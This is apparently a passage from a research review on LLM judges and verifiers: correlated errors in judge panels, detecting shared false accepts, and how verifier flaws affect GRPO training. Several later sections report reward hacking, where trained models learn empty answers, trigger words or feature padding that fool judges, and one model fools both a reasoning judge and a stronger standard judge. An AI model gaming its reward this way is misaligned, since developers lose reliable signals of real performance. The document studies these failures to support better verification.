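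Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three sources of sentences and found about the same number of effective votes, between 2.0 and 2.2. They note that the number depends on what the panel is for. If people choose three labels 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a count of errors treats the second and third labels as equally wrong, although people choose the second three times as often. For estimating how people's opinions divide, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most 4.

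Choosing the panel's members carefully works better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In every case, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

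### When two judges accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%, while lowering both error rates to 7% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share to 2.8%.

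This helps explain the results Gorbett and colleagues got when they paired 15 open models, reading most of the verdicts with probes on the models' activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for pairs from different families. A designer choosing a second judge should therefore probably give more weight to its accuracy than to whether it comes from a different developer.

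They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method gives both models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. If this happens with 6 of 100 pairs, the models share at least six errors. They may share more, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

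A classifier trained on both models' activations to find particular shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of claim it was trained on but only about 0.65 on new kinds. A classifier using only the better of the two models did slightly better, so examining them together had no special benefit. Ordinary probes trained to recognize true statements did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar kinds of claim.

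### How judges can differ and still share errors

Much of the apparent conflict between the results on rubrics and on panels comes from how researchers measure overlap between models' errors. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On one set of questions with four options, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Researchers can't use this measure for a yes-or-no criterion, because two wrong judges always give the same verdict.

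Peng and colleagues' figure instead concerns whether the judges err on the same items. If "overlap" means the items that both judges in a pair got wrong as a share of those that at least one got wrong, it depends heavily on the error rate. Going by their balanced accuracy, the three judges were wrong about 7% of the time on research reports. Independent errors at that rate would overlap by about 4%, so an overlap of 16.1% implies a correlation of roughly 0.2, and the figures for coding tasks imply a slightly higher correlation. Two judges that were each wrong 32% of the time, as Kohli's were on average, would overlap by 19% even if their errors were independent.

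A correlation of 0.2 is about half of what Kohli found, so the difference is partly real. By Kohli's formula, three judges with that correlation would supply about 2.1 effective votes. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. When a criterion is clear, the answer is somewhere in the output, and a judge may go wrong by missing a passage or being too strict, mistakes that vary between models. Deciding whether one ambiguous sentence follows from another depends more on interpretation, and models trained on similar text tend to interpret such sentences similarly.

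Judges also share some kinds of error more than others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. The two kinds of model often made the same mistakes, although the researchers had expected their different designs to lead to different ones. When a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong about a rating on a scale, the language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On yes-or-no criteria for medical answers, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 24.8% if their errors had been independent.

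Some of these apparent errors may come from the rubrics. The human raters had instructions that the judges never saw, so every judge could have misread a scale in the same way. Whatever their cause, the shared errors limited how useful the decision models were as a first stage. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. The system usually matched the best language model for less than half the cost, but with the cheaper language models, its accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points.

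### How random errors affect training

Judges and other verifiers also supply rewards for training. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers whose reward is above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of errors in such rewards, describe a simple way to measure how much of the signal survives. Let a be the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. On average, a right answer earns 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

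J = 1 − a − r

If a share q of the answers is right, the group's average reward is a + qJ. Subtracting this leaves (1 − q)J for a right answer and −qJ for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would give 1 − q and −q, so the errors multiply the whole signal by J. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.)

With a false-accept rate of 0.1 and a false-reject rate of 0.3, J is 0.6. If half the answers are right, the average reward is 0.4. Right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so each is 0.3 from the overall average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier. A model trained with the imperfect verifier still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more than right ones on average.

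J differed greatly between two verifiers that Gupta and Joshi cite. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based matcher wrongly rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

The formula assumes that judging errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Changing an answer's wording or format therefore can't make a false accept more likely, and the model can raise its average reward only by being right more often. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions left a J of only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When half the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model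 learned nothing.

This is probably a favourable case. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the Qwen model, gained 21.4 points on the same test from entirely random rewards, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model learned from the verifier. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Random errors can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

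### False accepts that a model can learn to cause

Suppose a verifier never rejects a right answer, but accepts any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase. At first, 30% of the model's answers are right and only 1% of its wrong answers have the feature, so the false-accept rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But an answer with the feature always earns a reward, while an answer without it earns one only about 30% of the time. Training therefore makes the feature more common, so it is rewarded more often and becomes more common still. If every answer eventually has the feature and none solves the problem, the false-accept rate is 100% and J is 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Every answer then earns the same reward, so the training signal no longer favors right answers.

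Egashira and colleagues added flaws to a verifier used to train a model on arithmetic problems. With one flaw, which rewarded any answer containing a certain word, the model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. With another, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a third flaw, which worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much more reward the flaw brought than an honest attempt, and on how often the model already produced the feature that the flaw rewarded, because a model can't learn to use a flaw it never comes across.

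The same thing happens with flaws that nobody added. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on mathematics problems against a judge model in ten runs. Training collapsed in five, mostly because the model had learned to write answers with no content. The reviewer that Huang and colleagues trained to compare answers failed in a similar way. Retraining the judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented such collapses, but a new search soon found other inputs that fooled it.

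Some systematic false accepts do little harm. Incomplete unit tests accept certain wrong programs, but in one study the model never learned to write more of them. The tests inflated its rewards by about eight points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. False rejects are also usually less dangerous, because a model gains nothing by causing them and can sometimes learn to avoid them. For example, one model switched to Chinese when a verifier rejected correct answers written in English.

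Rubrics add another source of error because they can reward the wrong things, which a better judge can't fix. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model trained on medical questions met more and more criteria according to a weak judge, but the share of these new passes that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge avoided this trend. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before training on 78.4% of the questions.

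A second judge may not reveal the problem, because it can share the first one's weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The model learned to write answers that fooled both that judge and the stronger one the researchers used as their standard. Using a fully reliable verifier on some training steps helps more, but those steps may have to be frequent. For the most damaging flaws that Egashira and colleagues studied, preventing collapse required correct rewards on every second step.

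### Training with an exact score alongside

Outside mathematics and code, researchers usually can't measure how far a reward has drifted from what they want. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out exactly which ones determine each decision. The model must explain a decision by naming those features. The exact score rewards it for including the features that matter and leaving out the rest, and deducts points for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

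They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several imperfect verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every answer without influencing training. Before training, the model scored 0.73. Two numbers in the last column come from two runs.

| Verifier used for training | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
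| Language model identifies the features named | 9% | 0.87 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |

(The language model's 9% comes from a separate test on the training rules.)

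The last verifier does not penalize irrelevant features. If three features settle a decision and the explanation names eight, including those three, the verifier gives the explanation full marks, although its exact score is only about 0.55. The model learned to exploit this by naming more features. In one run, the average number named rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. On new rules, the verifier's average score was 0.94, while the exact score was 0.67.

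Training against the verifier that checked only the decision made the model's explanations slightly worse, but they did not collapse. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random misreading did more harm than the survey's general finding would suggest. But with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, the judge misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, and training stopped after 150 steps. The result for the language model is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one run and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, which is much easier than judging whether the explanation was good.

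Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten runs with other software, another model and different settings. In every run, training against the verifier that ignored irrelevant features produced worse explanations than training against the exact score, though in three the difference was within the margin of error. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and they could not explain why it was smaller. They recommend that, before training against a verifier, developers test it on pairs of answers whose true ranking is known. They also recommend checking whether it tends to score answers too high, because in their experiments such verifiers did more damage than equally inaccurate ones that scored answers too low.
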